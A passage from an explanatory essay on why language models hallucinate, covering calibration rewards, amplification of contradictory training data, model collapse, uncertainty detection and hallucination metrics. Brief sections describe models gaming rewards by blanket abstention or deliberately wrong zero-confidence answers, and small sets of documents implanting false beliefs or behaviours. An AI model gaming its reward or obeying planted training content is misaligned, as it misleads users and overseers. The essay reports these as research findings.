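where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, whereas stating 100% earns −0.4. The best average reward for an answer with probability p is p², so the model does best by choosing the most probable answer and stating its true probability.

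Log-loss would not work in place of the Brier score here, because its penalties are unbounded. The same answer, with a 30% chance of being correct, would average −0.31 even if the model honestly stated its confidence as 30%. The model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a modified version of HotpotQA in which many questions lacked one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer them. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, was 0.37 after ordinary training on correctness and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was similar, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six other datasets, ordinary training increased calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward reduced it to 0.21, which is still large.

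One variant trained on mathematics lost more accuracy. Before that training, it was trained to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty. On other subjects, it had the best calibration, but its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training. The researchers suspect that the initial imitation training erased some of the model's knowledge.

Simple rewards can also make a model too cautious. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" that occurs when the rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors are fixed. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only errors and abstentions, so the algorithm reinforces abstention before the model has found any correct answers. Once every response is an abstention, they all earn the same reward and learning stops.

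In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), "I don't know" received the same reward as a correct answer. With that reward alone, a model could get the maximum score by abstaining on every question. The training prevented this by also discouraging large changes from the original model. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of facts about well-known and obscure subjects, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% relative to its earlier level.

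### Whether better scoring would be enough

Developers can penalise errors in their own tests without waiting for public benchmarks to change. According to the lecture notes, Anthropic used a score in 2026 that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0 for abstention. A fixed penalty of 1 still rewards guesses that are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues reply that a few tests that penalise errors have little influence beside hundreds that reward accuracy alone. That may be true of the field as a whole, but OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. This shows that leaderboards aren't the only influence on developers' decisions.

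Users may prefer an assistant that always answers, and a company whose model declines half of all questions could lose them to a competitor whose model answers more often. Open rubrics partly address this, because a user who wants a best guess can set the threshold at 0. The right threshold also depends on the use. In the lecture's example, a wrong birthday may be harmless in conversation but dangerous in a hospital that uses it to confirm a patient's treatment. A model can also give a vaguer answer, such as "sometime in autumn", but most tests give no credit for that either. These points don't establish that users would choose a cautious model if a more confident one were available.

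The scoring argument explains why models continue to hallucinate, but not where false statements come from. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". In McKenna and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA and PaLM made false inferences without any post-training.

The argument also doesn't explain which false answer a model will give. A model guesses the answer it considers most probable, so if a common fact has displaced a rare one, it will guess the common fact. Penalties for wrong answers help only if the model has low confidence when it is wrong. If someone asks for the bus driver's birthday and the model gives the singer's birthday a probability of 90%, it will answer "3 June" even if the confidence threshold for answering is 75%.

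## Whether contradictions and noise are magnified or averaged out

Training data often contradict themselves. If most documents give Ida Renshaw's birthday as 14 March and a few give 15 March, a model that exaggerates common patterns should answer "14 March" more often than the documents do. A model that fits the data well should give each date in proportion to its frequency. Exaggeration would make the model more accurate if the more common date is right, and less accurate if it is wrong.

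### Following the majority

Suppose that five independent documents each give one of these two dates, and that each document has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

If each document has only a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives 0.32. Adding more documents widens the gap:

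| Independent documents | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The documents must be independent for this to work. If four of the five copied their date from the fifth, the majority is right only as often as that one document.

It also matters whether the errors agree. Suppose there are five documents, each with a 40% chance of giving the right date. If the wrong ones all give the same date, choosing the most common date gives the correct answer about 32% of the time. If their dates are scattered across the year, two documents that agree are almost certainly right, and the same method gives the correct answer about 71% of the time.

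If a model gives each date a probability equal to its share of the documents, sampling from the model is like picking one document at random. When the documents are 60% reliable, the sampled answer is right 60% of the time. Greedy decoding picks the date that most documents give and is right 68% of the time, so amplification removes errors in this case.

### Random errors

Image classifiers can learn from labels that are mostly wrong if the errors are scattered. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested this in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image, they added up to 100 copies with random labels. A random label is right one time in ten, so with 100 copies, about 11 of an image's 101 labels named the correct digit and about 10 named each wrong digit. A network trained on these labels still classified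 91% of new images correctly.

The method also worked on harder images, though with less noise, reaching 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with ten random labels for each correct one. Rolnick and colleagues explain that the random labels push the network's weights in conflicting directions and roughly cancel out, which leaves a weak signal from the correct labels. The network therefore needs more data to pick up that signal. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

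The researchers also made some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one.

A short calculation gives the limit for evenly scattered errors. If there are K categories and a label is wrong with probability η, each wrong category receives η/(K − 1) of the labels. The correct one remains the most common if

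1 − η > η/(K − 1), which means η < (K − 1)/K

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, as long as the share of wrong labels stays below a limit. With ten categories, that limit is 90%.

This kind of averaging requires many examples that are relevant to the same answer. Every image of a 7 helps a network to recognise other 7s, so one wrong label does little harm. Other people's birthdays don't help to correct a misprint of Renshaw's birthday, so the model has nothing to average the misprint with if only one document gives the date.

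### Chess models that outplay their sources

A model that imitates people can outperform them by removing their scattered mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on the written moves of human chess games, without showing them the board or the rules. They trained three separate models, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively.

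At a temperature close to zero, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data. A proof for a simplified setting shows that a model can't outperform the best expert in its training data with ordinary sampling. If every expert is equally likely to supply each training example, the fitted model is an average of the experts, so its expected score is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best expert's. Lowering the temperature turns the average into something close to a majority vote.

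Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, the chance of choosing the move a strong chess program ranked first rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated probability of winning rose by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then make a blunder that other players at the same level would often have avoided.

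The third model did not surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the stronger players' games than in the other two sets, and they suggest that the model fell short because those players' moves were too similar. A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), likewise concludes that low temperature removes errors only if they are uncorrelated, because a majority vote keeps a mistake that most players make.

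### Falsehoods that agree with one another

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) directly compares scattered and shared errors. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data, while in another they followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem.

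Krestnikov then measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and all the possible wrong ones. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, a modest shift towards the truth. With the consistent rule, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when the right and wrong solutions were equally long, so it showed essentially no preference.

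Models with up to 3 billion parameters gave similar results, at 54–57% for random errors and 49–51% for a consistent rule. In another test, one visible digit of the problem determined the error, so a model could learn to predict it. The score fell to 43–45%, although this may reflect less confidence in the correct solution rather than more confidence in the false one. However, models somewhat favored the correct solution over one consistent false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in each problem.

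Greedy decoding can favor the correct solution over random errors even if the model has no preference for the truth. If the model assigns 50% probability to the correct solution and divides the rest evenly among ten wrong ones, each wrong solution gets 5%, so greedy decoding picks the correct one. This probably explains part of the difference in accuracy when the 86-million-parameter models solved new problems by greedy decoding. They were right 52.8% of the time after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the consistent rule.

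When the false rule was more common than the truth, models usually favored it. When false solutions made up 60% of the data, models gave the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs, and at 80% this rose to 90% of pairs. These models are small and the problems artificial, but Krestnikov also found that models did not filter out consistent falsehoods in Wikipedia paragraphs where "Japan" replaced every "France" and "Tokyo" replaced every "Paris".

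Popular misconceptions are a naturally occurring form of a consistent false rule. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model at the time was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues point out that this would be expected if the models had learned the false answers from their training text, since larger models imitate that text more closely.

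The result doesn't show that models repeated the misconceptions more often than their training data did, though people often treat it as evidence of amplification. The people who took the test were not a sample of web authors, and a question about a popular myth may appear online mostly where someone is repeating the myth.

Scores from later versions of the test can be hard to compare with these. For example, *ConflictScore* (2026) uses a version that puts web documents in the prompt and offers only two answers per question, so guessing would score 50%. The 2021 models had to write their own answers without documents.

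### How much misinformation it takes

A model can learn a false claim that is rare in the training data as a whole if the claim is common among the texts on its subject. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models typically adopted an invented fact after fine-tuning on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, of about 500 tokens each, that treated it as true. Less plausible claims needed more documents, and more varied ones. For one implausible claim, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced a measure of belief from 80% to 50%, even though the total amount of training stayed the same.

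Krestnikov cites a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that a roughly constant number of consistent documents can instil a behaviour in a model, whatever its size. Larger models usually train on more text, so these documents can be a smaller share of their training data and still influence them.

Amplification should be measured against the documents that could answer the question a model is asked, not against the whole corpus. If a corpus of a billion documents contains 1,000 about a rare disease and 900 of them recommend a useless treatment, a model that recommends it 90% of the time has reproduced the pattern in those 1,000 documents. This can look like extreme amplification because a tiny part of the corpus determines the answer.

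### What a model learns from two versions of a fact

Models that see two contradictory facts equally often during training tend to keep both. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, invented 1,000 people and wrote two biographies of each, identical except for the person's university or employer. After further training on these biographies, the older model GPT-2 XL gave the two versions average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. Three other models also split their probability almost equally between the two versions.

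Log-loss should produce this division, but a reader who sees only the most probable answer would not see it. Pham and colleagues asked about each person in five wordings. For 49% to 69% of the people, depending on the model, each version was the top answer to at least one wording. When two answers are nearly tied, a small change in the prompt can therefore reverse a statement that the model presents as definite.

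In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), researchers further trained three models while varying how often each of two competing associations appeared. The models' preferences moved towards the more frequent association in all nine runs.

Facts that change over time create a similar conflict, since documents stating the old facts remain in the data. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines cases where four open models could produce the newer fact if the prompt hinted at the date. Without the hint, they preferred the outdated fact in about 4% to 10% of these cases. The smallest model had the lowest rate, so limited capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

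A mixture can also lead to an answer that neither version supports. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", repeating each one 1,000 times. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital over the true one in 96–100% of cases. Tian and Rizoiu then had a program identify the capital by asking a model whether various groups of cities included it.

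A simplified version with four cities shows what can go wrong:

| City | In the first group? | In the second group? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | Yes | Yes |
| Madrid | Yes | No |
| Rome | No | Yes |
| Berlin | No | No |

If the model first answers "yes", which fits Paris, and then "no", which fits Berlin, the program picks Madrid. The training data contain no claim that Madrid is the capital of France.

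The real game used eight cities and seven questions, so that one wrong answer could not change the result. With Gemma-2-9B, the program picked the correct capital 88.1% of the time after the model was trained on true statements and 61.7% after it was trained on false ones. It chose the false capital only 10.3 percentage points more often, so more than half of the additional errors were cities that no training statement had named as that country's capital. Across the eight models, the program chose the false capital in only 3–21% of games, far less often than one would expect from the direct questions.

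Tian and Rizoiu found another kind of blend when they trained models on real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people faced legal action over the fires, and police had charged 24 of them with lighting fires deliberately. After training on the posts, models asserted in 15 of 36 answers that arson arrests had taken place, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on unrelated text.

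Many of these answers left out the inflated number but kept the rest of the story. When the researchers put the correct figure of 24 into the training posts but left the misleading wording about arrests unchanged, the models still repeated the claim about arrests. Correcting the most checkable detail of a false account may therefore not stop models from repeating the rest.

### How models weigh their sources

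Documents also differ in style and origin, and a model can learn which kinds tend to agree with the rest of its data. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, with five texts for each version. When one version was written like a newspaper and the other like a novel, the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability in 63.9% of comparisons. It also gave versions with correct spelling a higher probability than versions with errors in 59.5% of comparisons.

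To find out where such preferences come from, the researchers attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, most of the additional, unattributed biographies agreed with the first group. For others, there were only two conflicting biographies, one from each group. The model preferred the first group's version for these people too, and the preference grew as that group agreed more with the majority elsewhere. When support was evenly divided, the model had almost no preference.

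The same method reversed the model's preference for newspapers over novels, so that preference did not come from a fixed bias toward formal writing. *Taken out of context* (2023) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment with GPT-3. Two fictitious news sources described chatbots differently, while other training examples showed how the chatbots actually behaved. After training, the model more often gave the answers of the source that matched those examples.

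A model that learns which sources are reliable can correct errors that counting documents would not, because one reliable source can outweigh several unreliable ones if the training data contains enough evidence of its reliability. But Li and colleagues measured a source's agreement with the majority, not its accuracy. By their test, a newspaper that repeats popular misconceptions would gain influence, even on subjects with no majority view.

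Labels can also help with junk text, which takes up a model's capacity without contradicting other text. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, adding the website's name to each useful document restored much of the capacity lost to junk, presumably because the model learned which documents were worth memorising.

### Training on a model's own output

Errors and exaggerations may build up if models learn from text that earlier models wrote. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality and variety "model collapse." *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025), which draws on 2024 work by Shumailov and colleagues, describes models that gradually lose information about the original distribution until their output is uniform and often meaningless.

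Rare facts can disappear by chance even if no model amplifies patterns in its training data. Suppose each model reproduces its training data in exact proportion, and the next model trains only on a sample of that output, the same size as the original data. A fact that appears once, such as Renshaw's birthday, has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample. Once it is gone, no later model can recover it. The chance that it has disappeared after ten generations is about 84%.

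Exaggeration speeds up the loss and makes the less common answer the one that tends to disappear. If each model trains on the previous model's output and samples at a temperature of 0.5, a 70/30 split between two answers becomes 84/16 after one generation, 97/3 after two and 99.9/0.1 after three.

Keeping the original data largely prevents the random losses. Renshaw's obituary stays in the training set, and each new batch of output is a smaller fraction of the total. Take a pattern that appears in 70 of 100 examples. If each generation replaces the data with 100 new examples, the pattern's share typically drifts by about 14 percentage points after ten generations and 36 after a hundred. If each generation adds 100 examples and discards none, the variance of the share can never exceed

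(0.7 × 0.3/100) × (1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + …) ≈ 0.00135

This corresponds to a typical drift of less than 4 points, however many generations follow.

Accumulating data only slows systematic exaggeration. At a temperature of 0.5, the majority's share of the accumulated data would still rise from 70% to 77%, 82% and 85% over three generations, because the original examples make up a shrinking part of the total. This fits a proof cited in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) that stability depends on keeping the proportion of real data high enough.

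Researchers agree that repeatedly replacing real data with synthetic data causes collapse, but they disagree about how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that, in a simple case where models fit a bell curve, keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further.

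These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of failure. Some real data may be enough to stop errors from growing without limit over many generations, while a small amount of synthetic data may still prevent a larger training set from making the model more accurate. Neither result covers developers who check the generated text and keep only what is correct. A proof checker or software tests can reject a wrong answer even if it is the most common one.

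## Whether a model can tell when it is guessing

A proof checker can reject a wrong proof, but most factual questions have no such check. A model that answers them from memory can avoid false statements only if its guesses differ detectably from recalled facts. If guesses do differ, hallucination is partly a failure to report uncertainty, and better incentives should help. But in Guo and Li's theorem, some falsehoods score exactly as high as facts. If real models work that way, training them to abstain will suppress correct answers as well as false ones.

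### Asking a model to judge itself

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic ran early experiments on this question for *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities closely matched how often each option was correct. Accuracy and calibration both fell when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the model chose too rarely. The model was better at comparing answers than at recognising that all of them were wrong.

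The researchers then had the models judge their own answers to open questions. They showed a model a question with one of its answers and measured the probability it gave to the verdict "True", which they call P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed close to 50%. With 20 worked examples it was well calibrated, and on short-answer questions it improved further when the prompt listed five of the model's own attempts. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were correct far more often than its answers overall.

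A second measure, P(IK) (short for "I know"), estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. The researchers sampled 30 of the model's answers to each question and trained an added output to predict the share that were right. They trained one version on trivia only and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. The table shows how well each version separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

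| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The output trained on trivia generalized well to arithmetic but poorly to story completion, where it gave low probabilities to nearly every question. The version with more varied training did better on word problems, which neither version had trained on.

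P(IK) could reflect how hard a question is for any model, rather than what this model has stored. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so at least part of P(IK) is specific to the model.

### Comparing several answers

Another method needs no training, because it relies on asking the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answers agree. The difficulty is that "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ in wording but not in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by measuring disagreement between meanings:

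1. They sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. They group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other, and a second language model judges whether they do.
3. They add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to one. If the model's probabilities aren't available, they use each group's share of the ten answers instead.
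4. They compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each group.

Using the counting version, ten answers can give these results:

| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All mean the same | −1 ln 1 | 0 |
| Eight have one meaning, two another | −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 | 0.50 |
| All have different meanings | −10 × 0.1 ln 0.1 | 2.30 |

If a model has stored Ida Renshaw's birthday, answers such as "14 March" and "She was born on March 14th" fall into one group, and the entropy is zero. If it has never seen the date and picks one at random each time, ten answers have an 88% chance of all being different, which gives an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30. The entropy of the model's actual probabilities is ln 365, or 5.90, but an estimate from ten answers can't exceed 2.30.

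The method is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, which means that in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the lower entropy 79% of the time. P(True) scored 0.70, and the entropy of the exact wording scored 0.69. Some mistakes come from how the method groups answers. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method put the two dates in separate groups and rated the answer as uncertain.

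The researchers also trained a detector on the models' internal activity. It scored 0.69 on questions like those it was trained on, and lower on questions from a different set. This matches the results for P(IK) and limits the use of such detectors on subjects their developers did not anticipate.

For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

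These results suggest that hallucination is partly a failure to report uncertainty. A single answer does not show how widely the model's probabilities are spread, but drawing enough samples does.

### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers disagree, so it misses errors that the model makes consistently. Suppose the singer who shares Renshaw's name has overshadowed her, and the model gives "3 June" a probability of 90% when asked about the bus driver. In a typical set of ten answers, nine are "3 June" and one is another date. The entropy of this set is 0.33, lower than the 0.50 for a model that gives the correct date eight times out of ten.

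Amplification can reduce entropy without adding knowledge. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 turns a 70/30 split between two answers into 84/16 and lowers the entropy from 0.61 to 0.43 nats. If the more common answer is wrong, the model gives it more often and appears more certain of it.

Good calibration doesn't rule out such errors, because calibration is averaged over many questions. Suppose that 90 of 100 questions are about the singer and 10 are about the bus driver, and that the model gives "3 June" a probability of 90% every time. That answer is correct for the 90 questions about the singer, so the model is perfectly calibrated, even though it is wrong on all 10 about the bus driver.

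Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy misses consistent errors, but argue that arbitrary errors are a main category because semantic entropy outperformed detectors that can catch both kinds. This is weak evidence at best, since those detectors may have been worse at catching errors of every kind. The tests also asked questions without providing the source documents, which makes guessing more common.

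### What post-training does to confidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's calibration got worse during post-training. Post-training also greatly improved its score on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. Post-training can therefore remove some errors while making the model's confidence a less reliable guide to the errors that remain.

Kadavath and colleagues found that much of this damage could be reversible. An assistant they had trained on human preferences appeared badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. That result would be expected if training had raised the model's probabilities to a power of about 2.5. Such training would turn a 70/30 split into 89/11, and a temperature of 2.5 would turn it back. In that case, the model still ranks its options in the same order, but the exaggerated probabilities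 make a guess look more like knowledge.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended these tests to free-form answers in more than 650 experiments. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B were better calibrated than the version that had preference training as well as instruction tuning.

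The researchers explain this with a version of the rescaling argument for calibration. Training can correct overconfidence in this way only if the network can estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. In a test on math word problems, the models that could most easily learn to make this estimate were the best calibrated.

The explanation also predicts that calibration may fail when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the model can't tell beforehand where the reasoning will lead. In mathematics, pretrained models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always correct, although many individual samples gave a different answer. A product that shows one sampled answer would therefore be wrong more often than one that samples several and shows the most common.

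This account requires only limited self-knowledge, because the network has to predict only what it will answer. The link between its confidence and the truth of that answer comes from training, which matches confidence to accuracy on average.

Later training can repair calibration, but a low calibration error doesn't mean that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a preference-trained model had a calibration error of 0.195. Adjusting the temperature reduced this to 0.113, and further training for calibration reduced it to 0.024. But when the researchers trained a model only to minimise calibration error, it moved towards random guessing, with 25% accuracy and almost no calibration error.

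Stated confidence has the same limitation. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.33 on a humour-rating task, and that a correction fitted to labelled examples reduced this to 0.03. However, the corrected figures had a Brier score of 0.235, only slightly better than the 0.25 that stating 50% every time would score. The correction made the figures accurate on average, but they still hardly separated right ratings from wrong ones.

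### Familiar names and default refusal

Studies of networks' internal activity suggest how a model might decide whether to answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic described a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that refuses to answer by default. According to a summary in *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, features that respond to known names suppress the refusal.

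The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it could find no record of such a person. Features that promote "can't answer" responses appeared to be active by default when a user asked a question, and the unfamiliar name strengthened them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

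To test the circuit, the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. But suppressing the known-answer features for Jordan only sometimes led to an uncertain reply, and activating the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

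Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. By changing these features, they could make a chat model refuse questions about known subjects or invent details about unknown ones. The features also interfered with the attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. The researchers found the features using sparse autoencoders trained on the pretrained model, which suggests that post-training gave an existing recognition mechanism a new use. This fits the view that developers can train models to report what they don't know.

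A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer, however. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, but when asked about the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, and when the Anthropic researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused to answer.

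This kind of error could combine with overshadowing. If nobody famous shares the name of Ida Renshaw, the bus driver, the model should refuse by default when asked for her birthday. If a singer has the same name, recognizing it may switch off the refusal even when the question is about the bus driver. The most probable answer is then the singer's birthday.

A model can also be familiar with a subject and have learned something false about it. In *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a small model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and changing its recognition features still affected the answer. The recognition mechanism apparently responds to whether the model has a strong association, whether or not that association is true.

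### Signals that do not reach the output

A stronger claim is that models detect their own uncertainty internally but fail to express it. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) argued for this in the first version of *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a paper they have since largely rewritten. They compared a model's internal activity on factual questions, questions it answered with hallucinations, and impossible questions. One measure was intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which similar states vary. For Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 11.8 for factual questions, 15.1 for hallucinations and 18.1 for impossible questions. They wrote that uncertain inputs had two to three times the dimension of factual ones, but the ratios in their table are only about 1.3 to 1.6 across three language models.

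The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the internal states and added a rule that forced a refusal whenever the classifier detected uncertainty. This rule, rather than the model itself, raised refusals on uncertain questions from 0% to 100% for one small model and to 99.75% for another. The result shows that the classifier can separate the groups of questions using the internal states, but it may have learned to recognise a type of question rather than the model's uncertainty about it.

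The explanation in the first version was that log-loss pushes a model towards complete certainty and leaves no stable point short of it. That is true for a single example, but the average loss over many examples is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true proportions.

The rewritten paper no longer argues that models detect uncertainty, and instead examines whether the right answer is present inside a model when it gives a wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson asked each of eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the same 500 questions from PopQA. The models answered 14–28% of them correctly. Ruscio and Thompson tried to decode the first token of the right answer from the middle layers, and counted it as readable if it scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight wrong answers of the same type, such as other birthplaces.

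Each of three decoding methods found the right token in 23–43% of the failures, depending on the method and model, but all three agreed in only 10–16%. With eight alternatives, chance would give about 11%. The researchers trained one of the methods to pick out right answers and trained a control on random labels. The method succeeded in 27–31% of failures and the control in about 10–15%. The difference is clear, but it suggests that the middle layers carry usable information about the right answer in only a minority of failures.

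The researchers next changed the final internal state so that it supported the right token as strongly as it does in successful answers. In most of the models, this made the right token the top choice in more than half of the failures. But the edit requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can't be used as a detector. It also worked no better where the token had been readable than where it had not, which makes it less likely that the edit brings out an answer the model already has.

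A model's final layer can give common tokens an advantage whatever the question. Removing the part of the internal state associated with word frequency changed which token the model chose, but rarely produced the right one. In these models, a general preference for common words does not seem to account for most of the errors, although a specific association between a name and a wrong answer still could.

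A coding error in an intermediate version of the paper distorted several results, and Ruscio and Thompson withdrew its division of models into those with too little support for the right answer and those with too much for a wrong one. The broader claim that a model can carry information about the right answer without choosing it still stands. It explains only part of a hallucination, since most of the full answers were still wrong after the edit had corrected the first token. Disagreement among repeated answers remains better evidence that models register uncertainty without expressing it, though it covers only errors that vary from one answer to the next.

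## How factual errors are counted and whether they are falling

Published hallucination rates for one model can differ by tens of percentage points, partly because testers divide its errors by different totals. Suppose a model faces 100 factual questions, gets 57 right and 37 wrong, and declines to answer 6. Four percentages describe the same result:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
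| Accuracy | 57/100 | 57% |
| Errors as a share of all questions | 37/100 | 37% |
| Errors as a share of questions attempted | 37/94 | 39% |
| Errors as a share of questions not answered correctly | 37/43 | 86% |

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calls this type of figure, 86% in the example, the hallucination rate in its AA-Omniscience test. The rate measures how often a model gives a false answer, rather than declining, when it fails to answer correctly. A rate of 86% does not mean that 86% of the model's answers are false. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% on that test in April 2026, but the split between wrong and declined answers used here is illustrative.

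The hallucination rate is easy to confuse with the share of all answers that are wrong. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, defined the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, then gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, the two figures could not add up to more than 100%, but they add up to 142%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so the model was wrong on about 41% of all questions.

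This way of counting also lowers a model's rate more for declining a question than for learning the answer. If the model in the example learned the answers to 30 of the questions it got wrong, its errors would fall from 37 to 7 and its hallucination rate would fall to 7/13, or 54%. If it declined those 30 questions instead, it would make the same 7 errors and give 30 fewer correct answers, yet its rate would fall to 7/43, or 16%. The rate can even rise when a model improves. If the model learned the answers to the 6 questions it declined and changed nothing else, all its remaining failures would be errors, and its rate would be 100%.

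### Recall without search

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 questions covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. A program writes the questions from authoritative sources and discards those that are ambiguous or too easy. Models answer from memory, without search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, so they may guess more in ordinary use than they do in the test.

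Another model compares each response with a reference answer. It marks the response as correct, incorrect, not attempted or partially correct, which covers answers such as "25" where the reference is 24.8. If c, i, a and p are the numbers of each, in that order, then

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

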